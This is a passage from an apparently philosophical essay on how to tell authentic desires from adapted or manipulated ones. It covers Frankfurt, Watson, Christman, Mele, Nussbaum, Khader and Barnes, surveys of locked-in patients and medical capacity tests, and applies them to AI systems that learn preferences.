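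The proposal helps less with the harder question of what Fred should aim for. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as success, and that the choice of a contested goal belongs in the band. If Fred's goal is to get rich, the restaurant is probably a mistake. If his goal is to cook for people, he may accept losing some money. If he has both goals, there is no benchmark for balancing them, so an AI following the criterion shouldn't call his desire a malfunction. The same goes for the motorcyclist, and perhaps for a smoker who knows the risks. This result seems sensible, but it follows because the criterion, much like Hume's view, provides no way to judge people's ends.

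Kazeev and Phan don't always defer to people's desires. They attribute late-night video watching to weak self-control combined with products designed to capture attention, not to a desire to lose sleep. They also recommend that AI systems learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, which is another full-information test. Someone has to decide which consequences to include and how vividly to present them, so the two teams could disagree about the videos just as they did about the restaurant.

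The border of the band is uncertain too. Kazeev and Phan list gender roles among the values that have no external benchmark, so by their criterion, disagreements about gender roles should fall within the band unless one side violates the floor. Yet they want the floor to exclude misogyny and caste segregation, and it isn't obvious which part of the floor caste segregation violates where the law permits it. Most readers will share their conclusion, but it seems to depend on a belief in equality that the four parts of the floor don't include. They accept that people will dispute where the boundaries lie. An AI that used the criterion to judge desires would need to state any such extra value openly. Otherwise it could report Fred's restaurant as a factual error when he has the facts right and only its designers' preference for safety counts against him.

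## Testing a desire by the person's own endorsement and its history

Idealisation considers an imagined version of the person who knows more. Many philosophers of autonomy instead look for something in the actual person's mind or past that makes some of her desires authentic, meaning more truly hers than others.

### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test in a 1971 essay, which Watson reprints in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt imagines several men who have the same physiological addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and has tried everything to get rid of it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt thinks this addict can truthfully say, when he takes the drug, that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would do what he could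 to restore it if it began to fade.

Frankfurt calls this kind of side-taking a *second-order volition*, wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. Some second-order desires are not volitions. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving so that he can understand his patients, but be sure that he never wants to act on it.

If Fred wants his wish to stop smoking to win out over his craving, he is like the unwilling addict, and a helper who hides his cigarettes is at least supporting the desire he endorses. Hiding the willing addict's supply would frustrate a desire he fully endorses. The two addicts' cravings are equally irresistible, so compulsion can't explain the difference between them. Frankfurt accepts that the willing addict couldn't stop if he wanted to, but holds that he still takes the drug of his own free will.

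A third man, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his conflicting desires he acts on. He can reason, and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who takes it. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults. Because a wanton doesn't favor either desire, a helper can't side with him against one of them.

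Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers turned his account into a theory of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. These philosophers usually say that a desire is a person's own if she "identifies" with it. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a 1988 survey of the debate, Christman finds problems with both obvious meanings of that word. If identifying with a desire means admitting that one has it, then even the unwilling addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, then a man's bad temper isn't his own unless he approves of it, and he would have to be perfect in his own eyes to be autonomous.

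### What the person values

Watson objects that second-order desires are just more desires competing with the rest. A man who doesn't care which of his ordinary desires wins might not care which of his second-order desires wins either.

His alternative, which he traces to Plato, separates wanting something from thinking it good. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Both see no value at all in the act, rather than some value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people do value what they want, but the strength of the desire is out of proportion to the value.

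Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when these values move her, but not when something else moves her against them. He also thinks people usually start by considering what is worth doing, not which desires they would like to have. That seems right about Fred, who thinks about restaurants when deciding whether to open one, and hardly ever about his desire for one.

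Guilt can be mistaken for a value. Watson describes people who feel bad at the thought of moving away from their family, or who are reluctant to divorce, purely because of how they grew up. If they see no good reason to stay, he thinks their reluctance expresses their values no more than hunger does. He also warns that some desires affect a person's judgement while they last, so that she sincerely calls something worthwhile only while she craves it.

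But people sometimes side against their own best judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't identify with that choice. On Watson's account, keeping the child would be less than free because it goes against her judgement about what is best, yet she may feel that nothing she has ever done was more her own.

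### The regress, and Dworkin's requirement

If a desire is authentic because a second-order desire backs it, something has to make the second-order desire authentic too. A third-order desire could do that, but it would need a fourth-order desire to back it, and so on. Frankfurt recognized this problem. He wrote that nothing stops people from forming ever higher orders of desire "except common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue", but he also thought that a decisive commitment could end the series for a good reason. For example, a man who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work doesn't need to ask whether higher-order desires back that desire.

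Watson calls this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't show that the desire at the top is the man's own. In 1987, Frankfurt revised his answer to say that a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change his mind. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, which is the absence of restlessness about one's motives. Christman answers the 1987 version with the example of a hypnotist who plants a desire and instructs the victim to keep identifying with it even after learning about the hypnosis. The victim has no reservations, and presumably he would feel no restlessness either.

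Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, had already added a condition to deal with such cases. A person must identify with what motivates her, and she must also have come to do so independently. Teachers and hypnotists both change what people endorse, so Dworkin has to distinguish influences that improve a person's ability to reflect from those that subvert it. The philosopher Irving Thalberg objected that this restarts the regress, because someone must now establish that the independent endorsement is itself authentic. In a thesis that tests Dworkin's account against works of literature, Vice (1999) argues that people can meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires, and required only that they be able to ask whether they do.

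Watson's own view is less vulnerable to the regress. On his account, a person can reject any one of her values, but only by relying on others. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no point of view left to judge from, so the questioning has a natural place to stop. But the values she stops at may still result from other people's manipulation, and Watson concedes in a footnote that brainwashing is as much a problem for him as for Frankfurt.

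### Endorsing what other people put there

The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* want what the state has conditioned them to want, and they are glad to want it, so they seem to pass Frankfurt's test easily. Frankfurt considers a similar case, in which somebody deliberately addicted the willing addict to the drug. He accepts that the addict and the person who addicted him may still both be fully responsible for the addict's taking it, just as two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for its going on. This is a fair point about blame, but it does little to remove the suspicion that somebody else produced the addict's enthusiasm.

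Manipulation can happen outside a conditioning laboratory. The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a "Deferential Wife" who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, though he doesn't defer to her in return. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Andrea Westlund observes that this woman appears to endorse her deference wholeheartedly, which would make her autonomous by Frankfurt's standard.

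Some philosophers would add that an autonomous person's motives must respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is neither sufficient nor necessary for autonomy. A skilled manipulator could install attitudes that respond to reasons very well. Othello might be too jealous to take in any evidence of Desdemona's innocence, but killing her is still his own act.

Marilyn Friedman raises the opposite objection, which Christman also reports. She imagines a woman who hates doing the dishes but makes herself do them because she was raised to believe it is a wife's duty. Under Frankfurt's test, the sense of duty counts as her own and the resentment does not, but Friedman thinks the resentment may better reflect who she is.

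The same could be true of another of Watson's characters, a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Watson offers him as someone estranged from a desire, but a reader could just as well think that the desire is the man's own and the belief about the devil is foreign to him. Still, desires that conflict with a person's principles aren't always more truly his own. The squash player's urge to hit his opponent also goes against his principles, and hardly anyone would advise him to embrace it.

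### How the desire arose

The squash player and the resentful wife have similar conflicts, but their histories seem to distinguish them. In 1991, John Christman proposed making history part of the test. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes Christman's first condition, which is that the person didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited her reflection and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

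Suppose the woman at the sink looks back at how she acquired her sense of duty. Her mother praised her for clearing the table, and her brothers never washed a plate. Under Christman's test, if she would have resisted had she noticed what was happening, her sense of duty isn't authentic, and she has no reason to treat her resentment as the feeling that isn't really hers. If she is grateful for that childhood, her sense of duty passes the test. The history can be unpleasant or irrational, as long as the person wouldn't have resisted it.

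Christman's 1991 condition gives an odd result for the man whom an app tricked into running by making false claims about his heart. He would have resisted if he had seen through the trick at the time, so by this condition his love of running isn't his own, even though he now knows about the trick and runs happily. Christman later moved to a condition of "non-alienation", which Quante assesses in *Autonomous by default* (2012). Roughly, the person must not feel estranged from the desire when she reflects on how she came to have it. This version seems better because the runner meets it.

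In both versions, the person judging the desire has been shaped by the history in question. Christman requires that nothing inhibit the person's reflection, in order to exclude people like the hypnotist's victim, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how hard it is to say which influences inhibit reflection without already assuming an account of self-government. Ordinary people may also be unable to carry out the test, since few could say accurately why they like their own job. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that such requirements appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

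Alfred Mele, who also thinks that history matters, gives an example that doesn't rely on the person's own judgment. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that many other things matter more. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers replace Beth's values with Ann's without telling either woman. Beth wakes up as Ann's psychological twin and works as hard and as enthusiastically as Ann does.

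Any test based only on present psychology, whether on second-order volitions or on values, must give the same result for Ann and Beth. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. Asking Beth might not reveal this, because if the dean's team did the job thoroughly, she would look back on the procedure as the best thing that ever happened to her.

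According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), many philosophers take cases like Beth's to show that moral responsibility depends on a person's history. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues instead that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible. Both views may be partly right. If the new Beth cheats a student to publish faster, the student can reasonably blame her, since she knew what she was doing and thought it worth it, but it doesn't follow that she chose to live for philosophy.

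Real cases are also less clear-cut than this example, since everyone is shaped by things they didn't choose, such as their parents and first language. Philosophers who think that autonomy is incompatible with determinism conclude that Ann is no more autonomous than Beth if causes outside her control fixed her values too. Most people will still want to distinguish the two. Ann could have reconsidered her values at any point over the years, but the brainwashers gave Beth no chance to weigh anything.

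### Whether some desires can never be autonomous

The Deferential Wife might pass all of these tests. She endorses her deference and can defend it calmly. If she also examines her upbringing and has no complaint about it, anyone who still thinks she isn't governing herself must object to what she wants.

Philosophers call theories of this kind *substantive*, in contrast to *procedural* theories that look only at how people form and endorse their desires. On the strong version, a preference for subservience can't be autonomous, however the person came by it. Susan Babbitt argues that habitual servility defines this woman's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy doesn't apply to such a self. Weaker versions allow any desire but require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect. Marina Oshana looks at circumstances instead. She thinks autonomy requires actual power over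 the important choices in one's life, which a slave lacks whatever he feels about it. (Desires that people have adapted to deprivation raise related problems.)

Oshana's example is a hypothetical woman under the Taliban who embraces extreme dependence out of religious piety. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* describes how the debate over whether devout women are autonomous has centred on this example. Uma Narayan offers a real case, the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They readily say that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it signifies and the standing it gives them over other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. She would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious impairment or outright coercion.

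The main objection to strong substantive theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy puts it, is that they reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable. The objection looks right, and it matters a great deal if autonomy is what protects people from interference. A critic who thinks the Deferential Wife's ideals are bad can tell her so, but if he calls them non-autonomous, he treats his disagreement with her as a defect in her and no longer has to show that she is wrong.

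Strong theorists are right that the Deferential Wife makes very few decisions. But someone can freely choose a life in which she will decide little, as army recruits do, and we can say that her life has little autonomy without denying that the choice was hers. Westlund's compromise is that women can be autonomously committed to norms that subordinate them if they hold themselves answerable for the commitment, meaning they are prepared to respond when others challenge it. A wife who could only repeat that her husband knows best would presumably not qualify.

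### A widow who joins a strict order

Ruth, a 52-year-old chemistry teacher, lost her husband in March. By October she had applied to join a religious order whose members keep silent for most of the day, obey a prioress and see their families twice a year. She had gone to church all her life without thinking much about it. One of the nuns sat with her during her husband's illness, answered her questions and urged her to keep seeing her friends. Ruth says she would never have considered the order if he had lived, and that this doesn't trouble her. She gives the same reasons in good weeks and bad ones. Some evenings she badly wants to go out with her friends, and she hopes this wish won't keep her from joining. She can leave at any time in the four years before her final vows. Her sister thinks she wants to join only because she is grieving.

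| Test | What decides it | Is the desire Ruth's own? | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | She wants the wish to join to win | Yes | She doesn't care which wish wins |
| Watson | She defends the choice in calm weeks too | Yes | She believes in it only when the grief is at its worst |
| Dworkin | The nun helped her to think | Yes | The nun isolated her and called the death a punishment |
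| Christman | She knows that grief began it and doesn't mind | Yes | She would be dismayed to find that she only wanted someone to give her orders |
| Mele | She had months to weigh the idea herself | Yes | Someone implanted the vocation |
| Self-respect (weak substantive) | She thinks she matters as much as anyone | Yes | She thinks she deserves nothing better |
| Content (strong substantive) | She wants a life of obedience | No | Nothing, as long as obedience is what she wants |
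| Oshana | She can still leave | Yes for now, doubtful after final vows | She has no money and nowhere else to go |

The strong substantive verdict gives Ruth's sister no evidence that grief has affected Ruth, because it would have been the same if Ruth had joined at twenty with her whole family in good health. Watson's and Christman's tests come closer to the sister's worry, as does a minimal account by Sarah Buss, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Buss presumes that people govern themselves unless an affliction such as intense pain, fear or depression is distorting their reasoning. Ordinary sadness wouldn't count, but a depression that left Ruth unable to imagine enjoying anything again might.

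If Ruth sounds calm in one conversation in October, that can't show whether she has made up her mind or is numb, and she might not know herself. She has been a widow for only seven months, and grief may be shaping the reasons she gives for joining the order. The four years before her final vows will test her desire better than any question her sister could ask now, provided that the order really lets her see her friends and leave if she wants to.

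Watson contrasts a man who blames the devil for his desires with a celibate who thinks sex is good but gives it up for something he considers better. Ruth now sounds like the celibate, since she talks about her friends as a loss. If she began to call her evenings out a temptation and responded to each one with a longer fast, Friedman's suspicion that the unwanted wish is the truer one would be much harder to dismiss. Frankfurt's test would still give the same result, because Ruth would still want not to act on that wish.

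## Desires adapted to deprivation or disability

Ruth could have gone on teaching chemistry, so the religious order was one option among several. Many people have far fewer options, and over the years they come to want little more than they can get. An *adaptive preference* is one that someone forms or lowers in response to limited options. An AI that predicts such a preference accurately and serves it may help keep the person deprived. But if it treats the preference as a malfunction, it may be dismissing someone who has made a good life in difficult circumstances.

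### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (2016) uses the fox in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, to criticise the version of utilitarianism on which a society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get them, so his wants can hardly justify keeping them from him.

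Elster objects to only some of the desires that are shaped by a person's available options. He distinguishes adaptation, in which a desire changes without the person's control or awareness, from deliberate character planning, in which a person sees that something is out of reach and sets out to want something else. The fox in the fable would be doing the latter if he trained himself to enjoy a fruit he could reach. Elster also separates adaptation from learning. Someone who prefers the city while living there, and the country after moving to it, has adapted and would probably switch back just as easily. A preference learned from experience usually lasts when the options change.

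In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies to Elster that unconscious adaptation is often good. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to fly or play professional basketball. Most people drop such wishes without deciding to, and are probably better off. Under feudalism, people stopped hoping for political equality in much the same way, but that seems a loss. Nussbaum argues that Elster can't explain the difference without saying which goods people have a right to.

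### Why satisfaction can't measure justice

The economist Amartya Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be worse fed and less healthy. A government that assigned doctors based on these ratings would have given priority to the men. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), a paper on adaptation and disability, gives the widowers' figure as 48.5%.

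Sen thinks the widows had learned to expect little. Nussbaum adds that privileged people can make the opposite mistake, and that the widowers may have felt unusually discontented after losing the wives who looked after them. In either case, what people said about their health was a poor guide to who needed a doctor.

The widows also differ from the fox, who once wanted the grapes. A woman who has never had decent health care has no earlier desire to give up. Nussbaum met several women like this in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. She didn't protest, because she thought things were that way and always would be. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to women who had been severely malnourished and had lacked reliable clean water, but hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme,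 they began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were less satisfied than before, so an official who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the programme had made their lives worse.

Brandt's test of vivid, repeated facts is meant to correct these preferences through better information, but Nussbaum doubts that it works without help from Brandt's own values. In one of Brandt's examples, a rich man who grew up poor still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread. Brandt calls the man's desire to save exaggerated, but nobody can say how much saving is too much without some view of what money is for.

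Nussbaum prefers to state her values openly. Her *capabilities approach* lists the opportunities that every citizen should have, including nourishment, health, bodily safety, literacy, political rights and emotional attachments. Citizens have no duty to use these opportunities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that having valuable options matters whether or not people take them up. Someone who is fasting may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but could eat. When a society chooses its basic principles, Nussbaum would count a habitual preference for having something on the list but give no weight to an equally habitual preference against having it.

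That looks one-sided, but Nussbaum's main defence is that people who gain these opportunities rarely want to lose them. Women who learn to read are glad of it, and women who have learned to stand up to domestic violence don't go back to accepting it. Some return to traditional lives, but they seldom want to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but still fiercely opposed a campaign to make all women wear it. This evidence is suggestive, though much of it comes from women who had taken part in programmes designed to change how they saw their lives.

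Critics also charge that outsiders who use the idea are telling poor women what to want. Nussbaum responds by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote from a British prison that most Indians had come to think like good country-house servants, pleased by an occasional cup of tea in the drawing room. Nehru saw recognising this as a step towards independence. But he was describing his own people, himself included, which gave him a standing to make the criticism that a foreign official or an AI wouldn't have.

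Nussbaum's appeal to agreement is also circular. She hopes that people from many cultures will agree on her list, but only reliable preferences count towards that agreement, and a preference against the list doesn't count as reliable. To avoid this, *What are Adaptive Preferences?* suggests that people must have had an opportunity before their rejection of it counts, but that they don't need to value it. This test would count the preference of a monk who had other options and gave up his possessions, but not that of a woman who wants equally little because she has never had money of her own.

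Even with this repair, the list has limited use. A government or an employer can use it to conclude that Jayamma should get equal pay, but it doesn't justify making her resent her job or having her assistant stop helping her get to it.

### Bargaining with bad options

The philosopher Serene Khader keeps a standard of human flourishing but objects to treating deprived people as dupes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book, quotes her definition of an adaptive preference, which has three conditions. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we believe the person might change it after examining it and living in better conditions. The third condition makes the diagnosis partly a prediction, which may be wrong.

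Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. First, they mistake making the best of a bad situation for a settled preference. An AI that learns from behaviour is especially prone to this, since Jayamma's choice of the kiln shows only that she preferred it to her other options, and equal pay wasn't one of them. Outsiders also overlook trade-offs that somebody else has imposed. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV. She may understand the danger and still judge that she would lose income and physical safety if she angered him. Finally, outsiders mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

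Khader thinks outsiders can avoid these mistakes by starting with only a vague idea of flourishing and working out the details with the people concerned. When a woman is choosing rationally among bad options, Khader thinks they should change the options rather than her preferences. The reviewer wonders why Khader calls such preferences adaptive if nothing is wrong with them. Khader also admits that some people don't want to flourish even after discussion, and these are the hard cases for her theory.

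*What are Adaptive Preferences?* answers the reviewer's question well by pointing out that a preference can mislead us about what is good for a person or about what justice requires others to give them. A kidnap victim's attachment to the kidnapper misleads in both ways. The fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, might be better off with them, but nobody owes them to him. When a widow goes hungry so that her children can eat, her preference may be a good guide to her interests in a terrible situation, especially if she cares more about her children than about herself or will need them to look after her later. But her preference doesn't justify giving widows less food than widowers.

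Under this distinction, a helper can say that the widow deserves more without claiming that her reasoning is faulty. Her desire isn't a malfunction in the sense that matters for correction.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptation more directly, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not she ever does reflect. He resists the objection that someone with very low aims may be wasting her life. He concedes that he still has to say what kind of reflection counts, since requiring full information would ask too much, but a person can endorse nearly anything after careless reflection.

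Bruckner's test works for the would-be opera singer, who can look back without regret. Jayamma's case is harder, because her low expectations might also survive reflection. She could be rational in putting up with her work at the kiln even if her employer treated her unfairly. Bruckner and Nussbaum therefore disagree less than they seem to, since he mostly asks whether people reason well and she asks what a society owes them.

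### Barnes on disability

Many disabled people say that they like their lives and wouldn't change them. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing this testimony as adaptation. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* sets out her argument that the dismissal is circular. If disability is the absence of basic goods such as physical health, a disabled life can't be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. Anyone who prefers the disabled life then prefers something worse, so the preference is adaptive and doesn't count. This reasoning assumes that disability makes life worse, then uses that assumption to reject the testimony of the people best placed to say whether it does.

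Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison between most people's view today that being disabled is obviously worse than not being disabled and most people's view in the 1950s that being gay was obviously worse than being straight. The comparison shows why the confidence of people who aren't disabled is weak evidence that being disabled is worse. It doesn't prove that disability is harmless, since common sense is often right.

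Barnes holds that disability is a "mere difference". In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she answers their objection that this view can't explain why causing a disability is wrong. She has also argued that people can accept her account of disability as a minority difference (2009) without concluding that they may cause disability or withhold medical treatment. So an AI can take a disabled person's satisfaction seriously without first settling that dispute.

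*What are Adaptive Preferences?* agrees that disabled people's satisfaction usually deserves trust, but argues that Barnes misreads the capabilities approach, in which being able to use one's senses needn't mean using all five. Deaf people often lose education, work and company because hearing people have organised all three around speech, and few of them count that exclusion among the things they like about being deaf. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different because they take away important opportunities however well society treats the person. If someone who has adapted to constant pain says their own life is good, the paper would accept that, but it wouldn't let them decide that nobody is entitled to pain relief.

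### What people with locked-in syndrome report

People with *locked-in syndrome* are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brainstem, and many communicate by moving their eyes. Outsiders often imagine that such a life is unbearable. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Respondents rated their well-being from +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome, to −5, their worst period ever.

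Of the 65 people in the final analysis, 47 (72%) gave a score of zero or more, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy. The median score was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18. Relatively few people scored near the middle of the scale, so an average across all 65 would have been close to hardly anyone's actual score.

The 72% is much less certain than it sounds, because 77 people never replied and Bruno and colleagues excluded another 26 who had left out answers about their quality of life. Those 26 were in more pain and had less education than the rest. The 47 happy people were only 28% of everyone invited. That would be the true figure for the association if all the missing people were unhappy, and it would be 89% if they were all happy. It is probably somewhere between, but we can't tell where from the survey. The association's members may also be better connected than other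 patients, and they needed a carer's help to answer. Bruno and colleagues think most of these biases made the group look happier than it was. But people with paraplegia may remember their past as better than it was, which would lower their current scores.

People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier. They may have adjusted, or the unhappiest may have died earlier. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed patients over six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 people who answered in both 2007 and 2013 reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the degree of physical handicap in 2007 didn't correlate with quality of life in 2013. Following the same people over time gives better evidence than one survey,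 but it again leaves out anyone who died or stopped answering.

In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a 2023 review of the research, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama report that patients' quality of life is better than their relatives and carers assume. Bruno and colleagues cite similar underestimates for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses people. They warn that healthy people and doctors may wrongly think a locked-in life isn't worth living. But they didn't ask healthy people to use the same scale, so their survey can't show how large the gap is.

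Part of the gap could come from patients using "good" to mean good for a person in this condition. Bruno and colleagues chose a scale based on each person's own memories to reduce this problem, and low standards alone can't easily explain a median of +3 on it. Healthy people probably focus on what they would lose and underestimate what they would still enjoy.

Any system that learns treatment preferences by asking healthy people to imagine being ill could predict their answers perfectly and still be wrong about what they would want after a year of living with the condition. For the same reason, Bruno and colleagues suggest a waiting period when newly locked-in patients ask to die.

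But an AI can't infer from a patient's happiness what treatment the patient wants either. Only half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Only 21% of all respondents spent most of the day on activities they considered important, so being content overall didn't mean they had everything they wanted.

### Resignation or successful adjustment

Suppose Nadia used to climb mountains, but injured her spine five years ago and now uses a wheelchair. She says she no longer cares about climbing and loves her chess club. She also says she no longer enjoys evenings out, and the last bus with a ramp leaves at six. Most people would admire the first change and worry about the second, but both happened in the same way, gradually and without her noticing.

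Nadia planned neither desire, so Elster's main test gives the same result for both. As a practical check, he adds that a desire can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to act on it and free not to. Nadia can't climb or get home at night, so this check can't rule out necessity for either desire. Both desires pass Bruckner's test if she would endorse them on reflection. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* suggests looking for an error in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. If Nadia used to go out for company and now says that the television is company, she may be making this error. But if she says the same about playing chess online with friends, she may have found company elsewhere.

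Barnes's rule separates the two desires. She trusts preferences shaped by facts about the person, such as her sex, sexuality or disability, and distrusts those shaped by unjust treatment. Nadia stopped climbing because of her body, but she stopped going out in the evenings because of the bus company. The distinction is less clear than it seems, though, because a club with ropes and a hoist might get her up a rock face. Whether she climbed would then depend partly on whether anyone paid for the hoist.

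Nussbaum's list also separates them, since everyone needs to get about and see friends but hardly anyone needs to climb. It gives the right answer about the bus, but it would give the same answer if Nadia had cared about mountains more than anything and found her friends boring, so it is a poor guide to which loss hurts her more.

The best test is probably to run a later bus. If Nadia starts going out and would hate to lose the bus, she had been resigned to staying in. If she goes out for a few months and then returns to chess, her preference deserves respect. One awkward evening after five years at home wouldn't show much. If the injury has really ruled out climbing, nobody can run the same test on it, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain by making her want to climb again.

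### Changing the options or changing the desire

Another advantage of a later bus is that nobody has to decide whether Nadia is mistaken. She can ignore it, and other people can use it. Persuading her that she is lonely requires a judgement about her mind, and may only make her miserable if there is still no bus. Nussbaum quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a neglected wife says that a woman who can't change the rules she lives under suffers less if she doesn't notice the injustice.

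Nussbaum nevertheless counts it as progress when people realise they have a right to something they can't yet get. The women in Andhra Pradesh needed to become discontented before they would press the local government for clean water. New options can change desires too, and Nussbaum (2014) argues in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* that having capabilities keeps people from forming pessimistic preferences. This favours giving people options first where possible, and telling them what they are entitled to when only they can demand it. More options don't always help on their own. Khader notes that a woman who starts earning may face more violence at home, and her reviewer replies that the answer is to both raise women's incomes and reduce the violence.

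AI researchers have used the argument too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues against building AI to follow revealed preferences (those people show by their behaviour). His reasons are that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt their preferences to deprivation. Drawing on Sen, he warns that an AI could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

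A job-matching system trained on Jayamma's history would predict that she wants more low-paid work, because she has accepted low pay for years and never applied for a promotion. It would therefore offer her nothing else. When she took the work, the system would record another correct prediction, so its accuracy figures would not reveal the problem.

Gabriel considers basing AI on people's objective interests instead, including the capabilities that Sen and Nussbaum describe. He thinks this approach has considerable merit but is incomplete, partly because it doesn't settle whose interests come first when they conflict. His argument also applies more easily to designers than to an assistant dealing with one person. Designers can make sure the system shows Jayamma better-paid jobs. If she has seen them and still wants to work at the kiln near her children, the assistant has no good reason to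 hide the kiln's phone number.

An assistant should also avoid assuming that people who don't complain are content. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 respondents reported pain, and most of them said they didn't tell clinical staff about it. Staff who inferred from this silence that the patients had got used to the pain would have been guessing. When asked, more than half of those in pain were willing to try other treatments, such as hypnosis or meditation.

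## The medical test of whether a person can decide

Hospitals have to decide whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment even though philosophers disagree about which desires are authentic. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and gangrene in her left foot. Her surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee, but she refuses, saying that she has lived long enough and wants her body to be whole when she dies. Her doctor of 15 years is worried because she has grown more confused over the past year and now seems depressed.

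The doctor has to determine only whether she has decision-making capacity, the ability to make this particular decision, and not whether her refusal expresses her true self or would survive full information. If she has capacity, her refusal stands even if she dies; otherwise, someone else decides for her. Capacity requires less than the more demanding theories of autonomy do. Sumner explains in *Advance Requests for Medically-Assisted Dying* that it is also specific to the decision and the time, so someone may be able to decide about one treatment but not another, or on one day but not the next.

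### The four abilities

Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, and Thomas Grisso, a psychologist, took their test from the standards that the law already used. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) lists four abilities. In the case of the woman with gangrene, they come to this:

| Ability | What the doctor asks her | How she might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Whether she has decided, and what | She accepts the operation every morning and refuses it every afternoon |
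| Understanding | To explain her condition, the operation and the alternatives in her own words | After several explanations, she still can't say what an amputation is |
| Appreciation | What she believes is wrong with her, and what will happen without treatment | She knows that gangrene kills people but insists that her own foot is only bruised |
| Reasoning | How she decided, and what makes her choice better than the other | She says she is refusing because she wants to live as long as possible |

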